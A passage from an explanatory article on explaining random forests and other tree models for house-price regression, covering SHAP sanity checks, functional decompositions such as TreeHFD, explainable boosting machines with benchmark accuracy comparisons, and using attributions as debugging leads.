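The sanity check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. If the attributions look much the same for a forest trained on shuffled prices, a user can learn little from them about the original forest.

The checklist would prevent many of the confusions in earlier sections, such as comparing SHAP values from two programs with different defaults, but it can't ensure that researchers pick a suitable test. In Sarpong and Commey's own worked example, a boosted-tree credit model, the faithfulness score is an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise. That test usually treats attributions as slopes, which SHAP values aren't, and the number is hard to interpret without another method's score for comparison.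 The checklist also doesn't include running the model on the particular change that researchers draw a conclusion about. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a fuller report for global explanations of regression models. The table lists each feature's average absolute SHAP value beside its coefficient in a linear surrogate, which indicates the direction of its effect. It also reports the surrogate's fit and how much the coefficients vary across resamples of the rows. A feature can have a large SHAP importance and a coefficient of zero, for example if the model's output depends on the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero. The resampling keeps the model fixed, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold after retraining.

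### Reporting the interactions

SHAP can't distinguish the forest from the decoy because it folds the interaction into the two attributions. A functional decomposition keeps them apart by writing the model as a sum of terms:

$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_j m_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

There are many ways to divide a model like this. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, choose one in which a feature's interventional SHAP value equals the feature's own term plus half of each pair term that includes the feature, a third of each three-way term that includes it, and so on. The terms for the large, new house are as follows.

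| Term | Forest | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| average | 277.5 | 277.5 |
| size | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| age | 32.5 | 87.5 |
| size and age together | 12.5 | −97.5 |
| prediction | 360 | 360 |

Adding half of the last term to the size term gives 43.75 in both models, but the terms are very different. The user can also answer their question from these terms. Because the four kinds of house are equally common, switching from large to small reverses the sign of every term that involves size. The forest therefore predicts a price of 277.5 − 37.5 + 32.5 − 12.5 = 260 for a small, new house, and the same calculation for the decoy gives 370.

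A user can also see from the terms why a feature that matters gets a SHAP value of zero. In an example by Hiabu and colleagues, the feature's own term is 0.4 and its half of an interaction is −0.4, so they cancel.

The number of terms makes this difficult, since thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Hiabu and colleagues' exact method is practical only when each tree uses few features. They implemented it for XGBoost and a special kind of forest, but not for ordinary random forests.

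In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) instead requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with the separate effects of its features, so it appears only if simpler terms can't represent the effect. For each tree, TreeHFD collects the split points into a grid, gives each term a constant value in each cell, and fits those values by least squares on real rows. It then sums the results across trees. This method has two advantages: it avoids averaging over made-up rows, and a feature that a tree doesn't use gets no term from that tree. Conditional SHAP has only the first advantage, and interventional SHAP has only the second.

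On nine regression data sets, terms for single features and pairs of features reproduced XGBoost's predictions with an error of 0.1% to 3% of the predictions' variance. For California house prices, TreeHFD's longitude curve showed a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area. Path-dependent TreeSHAP mostly missed this peak because it mixed the effect of longitude with its interaction with latitude.

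Random forests are harder to decompose because the computation TreeHFD needs can grow exponentially with tree depth. Bénard prunes the trees first, to a depth of ten in the one simulation with a forest, so the result describes a simplified forest. The errors in that simulation were often larger than for XGBoost, with a mean squared error of 0.29 instead of 0.04 for one interaction. Bénard measured these errors against the rule that generated the data, and suggests that the forest had learned the rule less well, so the larger errors may not come from the decomposition. A user can check how far the sum of the terms is from the original forest's prediction for the house being explained.

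### Using a model that needs no explainer

If explaining a forest takes this much work, it may be better not to use one. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the people affected can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires a black box, arguing that when many models predict about equally well, some are probably simple enough to read.

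The first argument fits LIME better than SHAP, because LIME's surrogate does make wrong predictions. Exact SHAP values are correct answers to a narrow question, but they omit so much that the forest and the decoy look the same, so SHAP users are in a similar position.

A common alternative is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the glass-box model that Microsoft Research developed and the heart-attack study used. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that an EBM's explanation of a single prediction is exact because the contributions are the model's own terms. An EBM with one term for a pair of features could reproduce the house forest perfectly.

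The usual objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. *TabArena*, a benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), offers recent evidence. It rates models by how often they beat each other. An untuned random forest is fixed at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. The benchmark also reports how much lower the best method's error is than each model's, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as a percentage averaged over data sets. These are the results for the benchmark's 13 regression data sets, as Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report them in *TabAbax*.

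| Model | Rating | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,497 | 10.3% |
| random forest, tuned | 1,130 | 16.4% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,105 | 16.9% |
| linear model, tuned | 397 | 38.8% |

If the best method had an error of 100 on some data set, then by these percentages CatBoost's error would be about 112, and the forest's and the EBM's would both be about 120. So an EBM is less accurate than boosted trees or foundation models, but on average about as accurate as a random forest. Someone who rejects the EBM for its accuracy should probably reject the forest too. Thirteen data sets are few, and the EBM's rating could plausibly be 185 points lower, so the user should compare both models on their own data.

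Among interpretable models, the EBM is a strong choice for regression. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression data sets, and the EBM ranked first. A direct comparison found no significant difference between its scores and those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The study included no black-box models, so it doesn't show how interpretable models compare with them.

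The gap can also be tiny, as on the heart-attack classification data of Bin Tareaf and colleagues, where the EBM scored 0.8430 and CatBoost 0.8439. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL, a foundation model, needed about 19 minutes on a GPU. Slow predictions also make KernelSHAP and LIME slow, because both call the model thousands of times for each row.

Already having a model in use is a stronger reason not to switch to an EBM than accuracy is. A bank may have bought its model from a vendor or spent a year getting it approved. And if a customer disputes a valuation that a random forest made last year, the bank can't explain it with the terms of a new EBM.

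Bénard found that when features are correlated, an EBM can learn terms for features that are irrelevant to the outcome. These terms still describe the EBM exactly, but they may mislead a user about which features are relevant to the outcome. Kaur and colleagues found that people can also misread an interpretable model's plots.

### Explanations as leads

Many users don't need a guarantee that an attribution is accurate. A developer looking for faults in a forest can treat a surprising attribution as a lead. Suppose SHAP attributes a large share of a house's predicted price to its listing number. The developer can change the number, see whether the forest's prediction moves, and discover that the agency numbers its listings by date, so the column indicates when each house came on the market. The attribution is useful even if its size or direction is wrong, because it prompts the developer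 to check that column, and checking a false lead would take only a few minutes.

Günther and colleagues accept using attributions to decide what to test first. A developer can use direct queries to check a suspicion, but needs some other way to form one. With thirty features, there are 465 single features and pairs the developer could try changing, even before choosing the new values.

Explanations are more dependable as a pattern across many rows than as single numbers. On data about hourly bike rentals, Bénard found that TreeSHAP and TreeHFD showed similar overall patterns, with peaks at commuting times on weekdays and in the middle of the day at weekends. But TreeSHAP's individual values were noisy enough to mislead someone reading them one prediction at a time.

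A strange attribution can help a user find a real fault in the forest, but reasonable-looking attributions don't show that the forest has no faults. SHAP can assign zero to a feature even when changing its value would change the predicted price, and people can overlook visible faults.
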